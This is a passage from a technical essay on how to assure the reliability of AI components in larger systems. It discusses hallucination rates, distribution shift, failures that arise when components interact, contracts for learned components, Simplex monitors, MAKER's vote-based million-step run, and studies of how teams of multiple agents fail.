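| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

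Opus gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. It would be the better choice for a quiz team, but Carbon might be better for a hospital, even though it gets fewer questions right. In a hospital, a blank answer usually delays somebody by a few minutes, while a plausible wrong answer could reach a patient.

These rates can change with a new model version or a different setting. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent on its high-effort setting but 4 per cent on medium. The test requires models to recall facts from memory, while the hospital's extractor has the doctor's notes in its input, so the extractor's rate could be very different.

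Narrow models have no built-in advantage in abstaining. By the formula above, a classifier that must always pick one of its categories has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent. Its developer can let it reject inputs, perhaps when its confidence score is low, but abstaining too often makes any model less useful. Epic's rule about the first hour is a crude form of abstention, and in Michigan it excluded nearly a third of the sepsis cases.

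### When broad training helps

There is a good argument that general-purpose models handle distribution shift better than narrow ones. A model trained on data from one hospital or one kind of camera will receive many inputs unlike its training data, whereas a model trained on very broad data has probably learned from something similar. For example, if a new doctor uses abbreviations from another country, a general language model may well interpret them correctly, while one trained only on the hospital's old notes would not.

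CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, provided early evidence that a broadly trained model can lose less accuracy than a narrow one when the type of image changes. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions collected from the internet. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained only to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet data set. Both were right on 76 per cent of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP was right 60 per cent of the time and ResNet-101 only 25 per cent. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72 per cent and ResNet-101 33 per cent.

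The two models had the same average accuracy on the ordinary test, which makes this comparison particularly useful. A buyer who looked only at that figure would have had no reason to prefer either model, but would have misjudged the narrow model's performance on other pictures far more than the general model's.

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs raised its accuracy on the ordinary test to 85 per cent, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets. So a developer who specialises a general model may improve its test score without making it more robust, and should measure both.

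CLIP probably did well on sketches because the internet is full of them, so they were more familiar to it than to ResNet-101. This suggests that broad training helps by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. There is less reason to expect it to help with inputs that are rare everywhere, such as the output of a new type of scanner. It is also harder to predict which inputs will be unfamiliar to a general model, because its users usually don't know what was in its training data.

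Results from image classification may not apply to medicine, and the medical evidence doesn't show which kind of model is more robust, because the sepsis studies tested a narrow model and its successor, while the studies of language models' errors compared general models with one another. To choose between a narrow and a general model for the same job, a hospital would need both tested on the same patients, first at the site that supplied the training data and then at others.

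### How the evidence differs for each forecast

The sepsis model is good evidence that narrow training isn't enough to make a model's average error rate predictable. A forecast of that rate was reliable only when somebody had measured the model on patients like those it would be used on. This is much easier when the model has a single job, since a hospital can check its results on a sample of the hospital's own cases. But the hospital can do the same for a general-purpose model that has only that job. If conditions are likely to change later, CLIP's results are a reason to prefer the broader model, though not a very strong one outside image recognition.

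The case for narrow models is stronger for predicting which inputs will fail, at least if failures depend on conditions that engineers can measure. The person detector for air taxis, for example, did much better within its limits on height, speed and camera angle, and an aircraft can check these limits in flight without another AI model. The 18 scales also help predict which questions a language model will fail, but a language model has to rate each question first. Many narrow tasks have no such measurable limits. Nobody has a short list of measurements that predicts which doctor's notes the extractor will misread, and KataGo's developers didn't know about the ring until an attacker found it.

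The worst outcome depends mainly on what the rest of the system lets a model do. However strange KataGo's blunders are, the worst it can do is lose a game of Go. Epic's sepsis model can fail to raise an alert, or raise so many that staff stop paying attention. As with the pedestrian detector's boxes, these limits come from the interface, so engineers can impose them on a general-purpose model too. Even within these limits, a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, whether a simple regression or a chatbot missed it.

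## When do guarantees about the parts hold for the whole?

The rest of a system can limit the harm that one bad component does, but a system can also cause harm when every component works. Suppose the hospital buys Design B's fact extractor from one supplier and its dose calculator from another. The extractor's specification covers drugs, doses, allergies and weight, and it lists all of these correctly. The calculator follows the hospital's dosing rules exactly, and it assumes normal kidney function unless its input indicates otherwise. Because the extractor's specification leaves out kidney results, the calculator never receives them and prescribes full doses to patients with failing kidneys, in whom some drugs can build up to a dangerous level.

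Testing the components separately would never reveal this emergent failure. The extractor and the calculator would each pass every test against its specification. The calculator would pass even on test patients with poor kidney function, because its test inputs include the kidney result.

Tests of the full chain can find the problem if it is common. If it makes one order in 20 wrong, 60 full runs have about a 95 per cent chance of including a wrong order. If it affects only one order in 10,000, because the drug or the condition is rare, 3,000 full runs have only a 26 per cent chance.

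Bloomfield and Rushby call such cases system failures, as opposed to component failures. They say that many of the worst recent accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, were system failures or began with a component fault that caused one. For AI, they still concentrate on component failures, because current models are unreliable enough to cause many failures on their own.

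### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) could not rule out other causes, but the board had little doubt that the software shut down the descent engines too early. (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed the mission.)

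Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown.

The lander's legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the movement could make a sensor give a brief false signal. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software recorded a touchdown, but it could not act on this record until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. At that height, it checked that no sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensors passed, but the software still had the record of a touchdown. It would have turned off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

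After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to shut down the engines. For the next lander, one added line of code fixed the problem by clearing the old record before each new reading.

Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at MIT, uses this case in her book *Engineering a Safer World* to distinguish safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements. The legs met theirs, because engineers expected some noise from the sensors. The software also met its requirements, because its engineers had been told that these signals meant a landing. Leveson calls the loss a "component interaction accident" and argues that making components more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

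In her view, safety is a property of the system, so examining one component at a time cannot establish it. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. One of her examples is a chemical plant that reliably produces its chemicals while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. A system can also be safe but unreliable, as when operators prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that is wrong for the situation.

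Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines the lander and four other losses or near-losses from the late 1990s. She found that in most of them the components worked as specified, but their combination caused the disaster.

The lander is a slightly imperfect example, however. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, partly to protect against false signals, but the detailed software requirements omitted this rule. The software therefore met its own specification but arguably not the system's, and an engineer could have found the gap by comparing the two documents.

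There were other chances to find the problem. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews. In June 1998 the team tested the legs together with the flight software, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. Before the landing, a group of JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. The accident is good evidence that components can meet their specifications and still destroy a system, but it does not show that such failures are impossible to foresee.

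*Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents by analysing hazards, even if they can't predict every sequence of events. The hospital could start from the hazard "a patient with poor kidneys gets a full dose" and require the calculator to refuse any input without a recent kidney result. This would work whether the result was missing because of a specification, a software bug or a laboratory delay. However, staff would sometimes have to wait for a blood test before starting treatment.

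### When improving a component makes the system worse

The lander's engineers at least had written requirements to compare, but a learned component often depends on other components in ways that were learned from data and that nobody wrote down.

If one of a model's inputs starts to follow a different pattern, the model may need to change the weight it gives to all its other inputs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one model's output is another's input, an update to the first can therefore disrupt the second, even if the update improves the first.

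Suppose the hospital's extractor does report kidney function, but always 10 points too high. The hospital trains a small second model to correct this, and it learns to subtract 10. When the supplier later fixes the extractor, the second model still subtracts 10, so the calculator gets a figure 10 points too low. Sculley and colleagues call this arrangement a correction cascade. It can leave a team unable to improve any one model without making the whole system worse.

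Combining models by vote has a similar problem, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* also covers. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 10 wrong. If no two models are wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. A developer then improves one model so that it gets only five wrong, but a second model also gets those five wrong, so the majority now makes five errors instead of none.

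It is therefore risky to calculate a safety score for a system from the scores of its components. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that does this automatically each time a developer changes something. As one possible rule for models that vote, Zhao suggests giving the group the score of its weakest member, and describes this as conservative. But a group can do worse than any of its members:

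| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 40 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Each model is right on 60 of 100 questions, but the majority is right on only 40. Real models' errors rarely follow this pattern, but a rule used in a safety case has to hold in bad cases too.

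*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi et al., 2017) studied these effects in a real system that captioned photographs in three stages. One component listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote possible captions from those words, and a third component chose the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct the output of individual components, then measured how the final captions changed. Sometimes a more accurate list of words led to a worse caption, which can happen when the correct words make an unusual combination. For example, a language model trained on very few descriptions of teddy bears in sunglasses may write about a person in sunglasses instead.

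The same experiment also suggests a practical test for developers to run before they try to improve a component. They can correct its output by hand on a sample of cases and see whether the whole system gets better.

### A theorem about combined abilities

Some combinations of components are dangerous because of what the components can do together, even if none of them makes an error. Spera (2026) formalizes this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A system starts with a set of capabilities, such as reading patients' records. Rules define which capabilities together produce a new one. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

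**Theorem.** Two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe.

**Proof.** Let u₁, u₂ and f be three capabilities, of which only f is forbidden. Let there be a single rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A component with only u₁ can't use the rule, so it never reaches f. The same is true of a component with only u₂. Together they have both u₁ and u₂, so they reach f. ∎

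At the hospital, u₁ could be reading patients' records, u₂ emailing outsiders, and f leaking the records. An inspector who examined each component separately would find that neither could leak anything.

The problem arises only if some rule requires at least two capabilities. If every rule requires just one, any capability the combined system reaches can be traced back through the rules to a single starting capability. The component that had that starting capability could have reached the same result alone, so checking each component separately is enough.

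Spera concludes that no architecture can rely on component checks alone, however good the components are. This follows if "rely on" means having a guarantee for every possible system. The theorem does not show how often dangerous combinations occur or that separate checks are useless. As Spera says, logicians have long known the mathematics, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a harmful one.

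Despite the theorem, engineers can check a combination if they know all the rules. They put the components' capabilities into one set and apply the rules until nothing new appears. Spera's algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the rule list. The hard part is listing all the rules. The hospital could have run this check on Design B and found nothing wrong, because nobody had thought to write down that a missing kidney result and a default of "normal" together produce an overdose.

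To find out how common joint rules are, Spera examined 900 records of software agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. About 43 per cent included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most of these steps are presumably ordinary, such as putting a flight and a hotel into one itinerary, so we can infer little about danger from the figure. It does suggest that engineers can't count on every rule involving only one capability. An automatic method found many of these steps, and Spera had not yet finished repeating the analysis on two further benchmarks.

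### Combining contracts

If engineers can't infer safety from separate checks, they can still write a contract for each component. Suppose the extractor's contract assumes A₁ and guarantees G₁, and the calculator's assumes A₂ and guarantees G₂. If G₁ implies A₂, the two contracts combine:

A₁ → G₁ → A₂ → G₂

The pair then guarantees G₂ whenever A₁ holds. Nobody has to assume A₂ separately, because the extractor provides it.

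This check would have exposed the missing kidney result. The calculator's contract would have to state the assumption that a patient has normal kidneys if the input doesn't mention them. The supplier's extractor doesn't guarantee this, so G₁ doesn't imply A₂. An engineer could find the mismatch by reading the two contracts, without running either component. The hospital could then require the extractor to report either the kidney result or "unknown", and the calculator to reject "unknown".

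The method works only if somebody writes the assumption down, and engineers easily overlook assumptions that have always been true. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, a number in that software that depended on sideways speed had always been small enough to fit the space programmers had given it. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and on its first flight in 1996 the number no longer fitted. Leveson describes how the main computer and its backup both shut down, as designed, because they had received the same unexpected value, which is called a common-cause failure. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

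A written contract also helps only if somebody checks that the components follow it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a ground program output the effect of the thrusters in imperial units, although the project's interface document specified metric units.

Learned components are harder to combine because they meet their contracts only most of the time, so engineers have to add up the failure rates, as for any chain of components. If engineers have proved a guarantee for every permitted input, it still holds when a neighbouring component changes, but it may not if they have only measured it in tests.

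Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for learned components but regard them as documentation of what engineers expect, and those expectations still need evidence. The contracts would include details that a simple output format leaves out, such as units, how long a result stays valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which it should be reliable. Zheng and colleagues also want a component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that it doesn't pass a guess to the next component as fact.

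Contracts are harder to write for components that receive images, because the requirements are about objects and the inputs are pixels. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose using a general model to translate between the two. In their example, a small NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The image model CLIP scores how well each camera image matches a caption about the cone, and a monitor counts the cone as reached if the score is above 0.4. A program can then check a requirement written in words, but the result is only as good as CLIP's matching, for which nobody has a contract either. The paper presents this as an early idea, with a single example.

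### Contracts that form a loop

The simple chain of reasoning fails if each component relies on the other. Suppose two warehouse robots work on opposite sides of a painted line, and each has a contract to stay on its side as long as the other does. These contracts don't ensure that the robots never cross. If both cross at the same moment, each robot's assumption is false, so neither has broken its contract, and they can collide.

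Adding an order in time removes the circularity, because each robot then relies only on what the other has already done. Suppose each robot starts on its own side, and stays there at step t + 1 if the other has stayed on its side up to step t. Neither has crossed at step 0, so neither crosses at step 1, and so on for every later step.

When the parts' guarantees depend on each other, they can be combined to show that something bad will never happen, but not that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two robots are each guaranteed to move once the other has moved, both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever moves.

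Most control systems are loops. A steering command, for example, changes what the camera records next. A learned component may break its contract on any pass through the loop. Suppose a loop has two components and runs 100 times a second, and each component has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its contract at each step. An hour has 360,000 steps, so the contracts guarantee only that the chance of a violation in an hour is at most 72 per cent. The true figure may be far lower, because errors often come in clusters, but this can't be established from the contracts alone.

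### Proving things about a taxiing aircraft without its camera

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps an aircraft taxi along the centre line. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off, and ordinary control software uses those estimates to steer. The steering software and the aircraft's movement are simple enough to analyse mathematically, but nobody can write a formula for how a taxiway looks to a camera.

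Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues published two studies in 2023 that deal with this by leaving the camera and the network out of the proof. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, they work backwards from the requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway. Their software calculates the weakest assumption about the network that would guarantee this, meaning the one that allows every pattern of estimates that is safe with this steering software and rules out only the unsafe ones. For example, the network can be quite inaccurate in the middle of the taxiway if the steering software has time to recover.

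This gives the network a contract based on what the system needs, so engineers don't have to guess how accurate the network should be. They can use the contract to choose tests or build a runtime monitor. The proof covers any network that meets the contract, whether narrow or general, but it doesn't show that TaxiNet does. If the contract refers to the aircraft's true position, a monitor would need another source for that position, such as satellite navigation, because the system relies on the network to find it.

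*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* replaces an aircraft's camera and neural network with an error model, based on how often the network gave each estimate for each true position in a set of labelled images. The paper uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway. It also finds that a runtime check for doubtful outputs could make the system safer.

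The result is a probability for the whole system, which is what a safety case needs. But it depends on the images being typical of real use and, as with the person detector for air taxis, on whether errors in successive images are independent. Suppose the network is wrong on 5 per cent of images, and an aircraft near the edge leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that the network is wrong on any three successive images is one in 8,000. If a shadow that causes one error also causes the next one 90 per cent of the time, the chance is about one in 25, even though the table of errors for single images is the same.

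### Handing control to something simpler

Unlike the methods so far, the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs no guarantee about the learned component. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers have proved safe. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still recover the system, and switches to the simple one just before recovery would become impossible. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a newer set of flight control laws and a simpler set based on those of the 747.

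A delivery robot that must not hit a wall shows how the monitor decides. Its learned controller can do whatever it likes, and its simple controller only brakes. The robot is moving at speed v, can accelerate at up to a, and can brake at b. The monitor checks every t seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, so the monitor has to switch if the distance to the wall is less than

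vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed. At 10 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and braking of 5, the total is 11.6 metres.

The formula doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the guarantee would be the same whether the controller was a small network trained for this one robot or the largest general-purpose model available. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with an older practice in which engineers built critical systems around bought-in software of unknown quality, and arranged each system so that they didn't have to prove the software was good.

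The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it will hit the wall at about 7 metres per second, even though the monitor and the simple controller both work as specified. Engineers can avoid this by assuming the worst floor the robot could meet, but then the monitor has to switch 22 metres from the wall, and the learned controller can't be used in a narrow corridor.

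The monitor also has to locate the wall. Engineers can test a laser rangefinder like any other instrument, but a monitor that relies on a learned detector has the same weakness as a car's guard with an incomplete list of pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering guards, so that each guard that uses AI has a simpler guard of its own and the last uses no AI. In their later paper, they add that an AI checker should be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Showing this for a detector of rare obstacles takes as much testing as for any other learned component.

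Finally, the system needs something safe to switch to. A delivery robot can stop, and Waymo's cars, which have a separate layer that checks planned movements, can usually pull over. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller has to be able to fly it. At the hospital, the simple controller would be a pharmacist, who takes over whenever the calculator refuses an input. This is safe while refusals are rare. If the calculator refuses one order in five, the pharmacist may get tired or not have time to read the notes, and the guarantees don't cover the resulting mistakes.

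## What happens when language-model work is split into small steps?

Each order in the hospital's Design B passes through four components, and perhaps only one of them is a language model. Some developers split a job into far more model calls. Their results range from a million steps completed without a mistake to teams of models that did much worse than a single model.

### A million steps without an error

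In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone went wrong after at most a few hundred moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

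MAKER asks the model for one move per call. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects several answers for each move, counting each as a vote, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

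To see why voting helps so much, suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are identical. (This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the vote.) Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have received w + k votes, and the probability of that exact sequence is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

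Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image like this, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them eventually wins, so the chance that it is the right one is

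1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99 and the required lead is three, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, slightly more than one error is expected, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99 per cent. Increasing the lead from three to four takes only about one more answer per step.

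| Required lead | Perfect run if 90% of answers are right | If 99% are right | If 99.9% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 votes | Almost never | Almost never | 35% |
| 3 votes | Almost never | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | Almost never | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 votes | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini got roughly 999 moves in 1,000 right when its answers were short, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three.

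Voting works this well only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The system would typically have to collect tens of thousands of answers before two correct ones matched.

### What made the puzzle suitable

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy that solves the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. MAKER would have followed a bad strategy just as accurately. A few lines of ordinary code could carry out the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions, separately from whether they can devise a plan.

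Each step also had exactly one right answer under the strategy, so MAKER could compare votes character by character, and the researchers could measure the model's error rate before the full run. The hospital's fact extractor is harder to check by voting because two correct lists might name the same drug differently, and another component would have to decide whether they match.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the researchers ran the model twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. One of them took 18 votes, although the right answer still won. In some of the wrong answers for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one.

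If the model had made that mistake more than half the time, voting would have made things worse. If it gives the same wrong answer to a step 60 per cent of the time, that answer wins 77 per cent of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and 98 per cent of the time when a lead of ten is required. One such step in a million would ruin the run but hardly change the average error rate that the researchers measured beforehand. The extractor would have the same problem with an abbreviation that the model usually misreads, because asking it ten times would make the hospital more confident in the wrong drug.

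The rule about discarding answers was partly a defence against this problem. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Such answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average, but it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors should have produced one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the researchers allowed long answers, especially if their software tried to repair badly formatted answers.

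MAKER's single run of a million steps without a wrong move is strong evidence of its reliability on this puzzle. By the rule of three, the run shows an error rate below about one in 350,000 steps. The formula predicts a much lower rate, about one in a billion, for a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The run is too short to confirm that prediction, which assumes that errors are independent, as the calculation for the hospital's redundant components did.

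### Teams of agents on less tidy tasks

Most jobs that companies give to language models have no ready-made strategy, and developers often divide them among agents that plan and talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents. The paper's first version covered 180 combinations of model, team design and task, and a later revision covered 260. The main experiments used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2025 or earlier.

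They tested four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- separate agents, which never communicate and whose results the system combines at the end
- a central team, in which a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results
- a peer team, in which the agents debate until they agree
- a hybrid, which has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to each other

All designs had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best kind of team on five of the six sets of tasks.

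| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (central) | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (peer) | +9.2% |
| Office work with software tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (peer) | +5.6% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

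The worst result was in Minecraft, where separate agents succeeded 17 per cent of the time, 70.0 per cent less often than a single agent. That design is closer to three short attempts at the same task than to a division of labour, so the result is weak evidence about splitting work. But the central teams did divide the work and still did about 50 per cent worse than a single agent. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, separate agents did about as well as a single agent and central teams did 19 per cent worse. Averaged over all the results, teams did about as well as a single agent.

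Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. In a financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs and a third compares competitors. In Minecraft, every item crafted uses up materials, which changes what the next agent can do. The fixed budget made this worse, because messages between agents used up part of what was available for the task. Central teams needed 3.8 times as many turns as single agents. A company willing to pay for more reasoning might get better results from a team, though it could also give the extra budget to a single agent.

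Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so the margin of error is typically about 20 percentage points.

### What "17 times more errors" means

The study also reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that central checking held this to 4.4 times. The revised paper describes these figures as "trace-level". They come from counting tokens in the records of the agents' runs, so they reflect extra work during the runs more than wrong final results. The first version defined amplification as a ratio of failure rates, but separate agents can't have failed 17 times as often as single agents, which already failed on 53 per cent of tasks.

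The teams' failure rates were much closer together. The average success rates that Kim and colleagues report imply that separate agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, central teams on 53.7 per cent and single agents on 53.4 per cent. Separate agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

Checking did seem to catch mistakes. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while agents working separately made 4.6 per cent more. But teams also had a new kind of failure, in which agents misunderstood each other's messages or lost track of who was doing what. The rate of such failures was 1.8 per cent in central teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which have the most channels of communication.

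Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given design would do. The model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success on configurations it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The amplification figure on its own did not significantly predict success.

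The most reliable pattern was that teams helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, but this is only a rough guide. Peer teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, which single agents completed 63 per cent of the time, and central teams did worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, which single agents completed 34 per cent of the time.

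### Do stronger models change the picture?

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on finding information on websites, and the best kind of team still beat the single agent every time.

| Model | Single agent | Best kind of team | Hybrid, predicted | Hybrid, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

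The language model with the best single agent gained least from a team, which fits the earlier pattern. Kim and colleagues report that their statistical model chose the best design for 87 per cent of the configurations held out from the main data, but for all three newer language models it chose the hybrid, which was never the best. Even separate agents did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models, although they did worse with GPT-5.2. An engineer therefore can't safely assume that a team design that worked with one language model will suit the next.

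Newer models have since replaced these three too, and one set of web tasks is limited evidence. An experiment with models from 2026 adds some further evidence, but it divided the work differently, between a language model and ordinary code.

### Moving exact work into code

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested splitting language-model work into small steps in software for editing three-dimensional scenes. A user types a request such as "make the chair legs taller", and the system has to identify which parts the user means, which operation to apply and what values to use. Gowda compared nine models, from one with half a billion parameters that runs on a laptop to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

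At first, each model did the whole job. Gowda then had ordinary code find the parts and choose the operation wherever the request was unambiguous. The code could do this because every object in the scene had a label and the list of operations was fixed. The model received the code's results and filled in the rest.

| Part of the job | Smallest model alone | Smallest model with code | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with code |
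| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding the right parts | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extracting values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Handling several operations at once | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All test cases | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

With the code in place, all nine models scored 86 per cent on choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored 91 per cent on finding the parts. The scores were so similar because the code now did this work. A user then loses little by choosing the smallest model. The improvement came from moving the work into code, since forcing a fixed answer format alone lowered the scores of all four models that Gowda tested that way.

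The gain was much smaller for Fable, the strongest model, whose overall score rose by one percentage point. Its choice of operations got worse because the code made mistakes that Fable would not have made. As models improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to split a task like this one.

The argument from assurance is stronger. Engineers can read the code, fix its errors and test it without a model, and those tests remain valid after someone replaces the model. But an error in the code becomes a common-cause failure, and switching to a different language model would not fix it.

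This small experiment covered a single kind of software, with 88 test cases and between nine and 22 for each part of the job. People also supplied the scene's labels. Naming an unlabelled part still depended on the model, and a scene with no labels would need that step first. The hospital's extractor does the equivalent job when it turns free text into a list that ordinary code can use.

### Where teams of models go wrong

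In 2025, Cemri and colleagues read records of teams of language models at work and built a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent departs from its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop |
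| Coordination | 36.9% | An agent ignores another's input, restarts the conversation or drifts off the task |
| Checking | 21.3% | Nobody checks a result, or the check is wrong |

These shares come from a first set of just over 200 records. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection has grown to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, so the current shares may differ. They are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail. A single agent can also depart from its task or stop without checking its work, so the coordination failures are the ones most clearly caused by having several agents.

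*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in systems whose agents have to agree on a probability. In one case, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Each stage's output probably looked reasonable on its own.

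Splitting the work among agents with different owners brings different failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines such agents, which keep some information private. They have no shared conversation history to lose, but they have new problems that depend on private information or on the owners' separate interests.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models would not be enough to prevent all of these failures. Cemri and colleagues compare teams of models with human organisations, which can fail badly even if everyone in them is competent. Their conclusion seems right for missing specifications, since a stronger model still has to fill in the missing details. It is less clear for coordination, because a stronger model may be better at detecting messages that make no sense.

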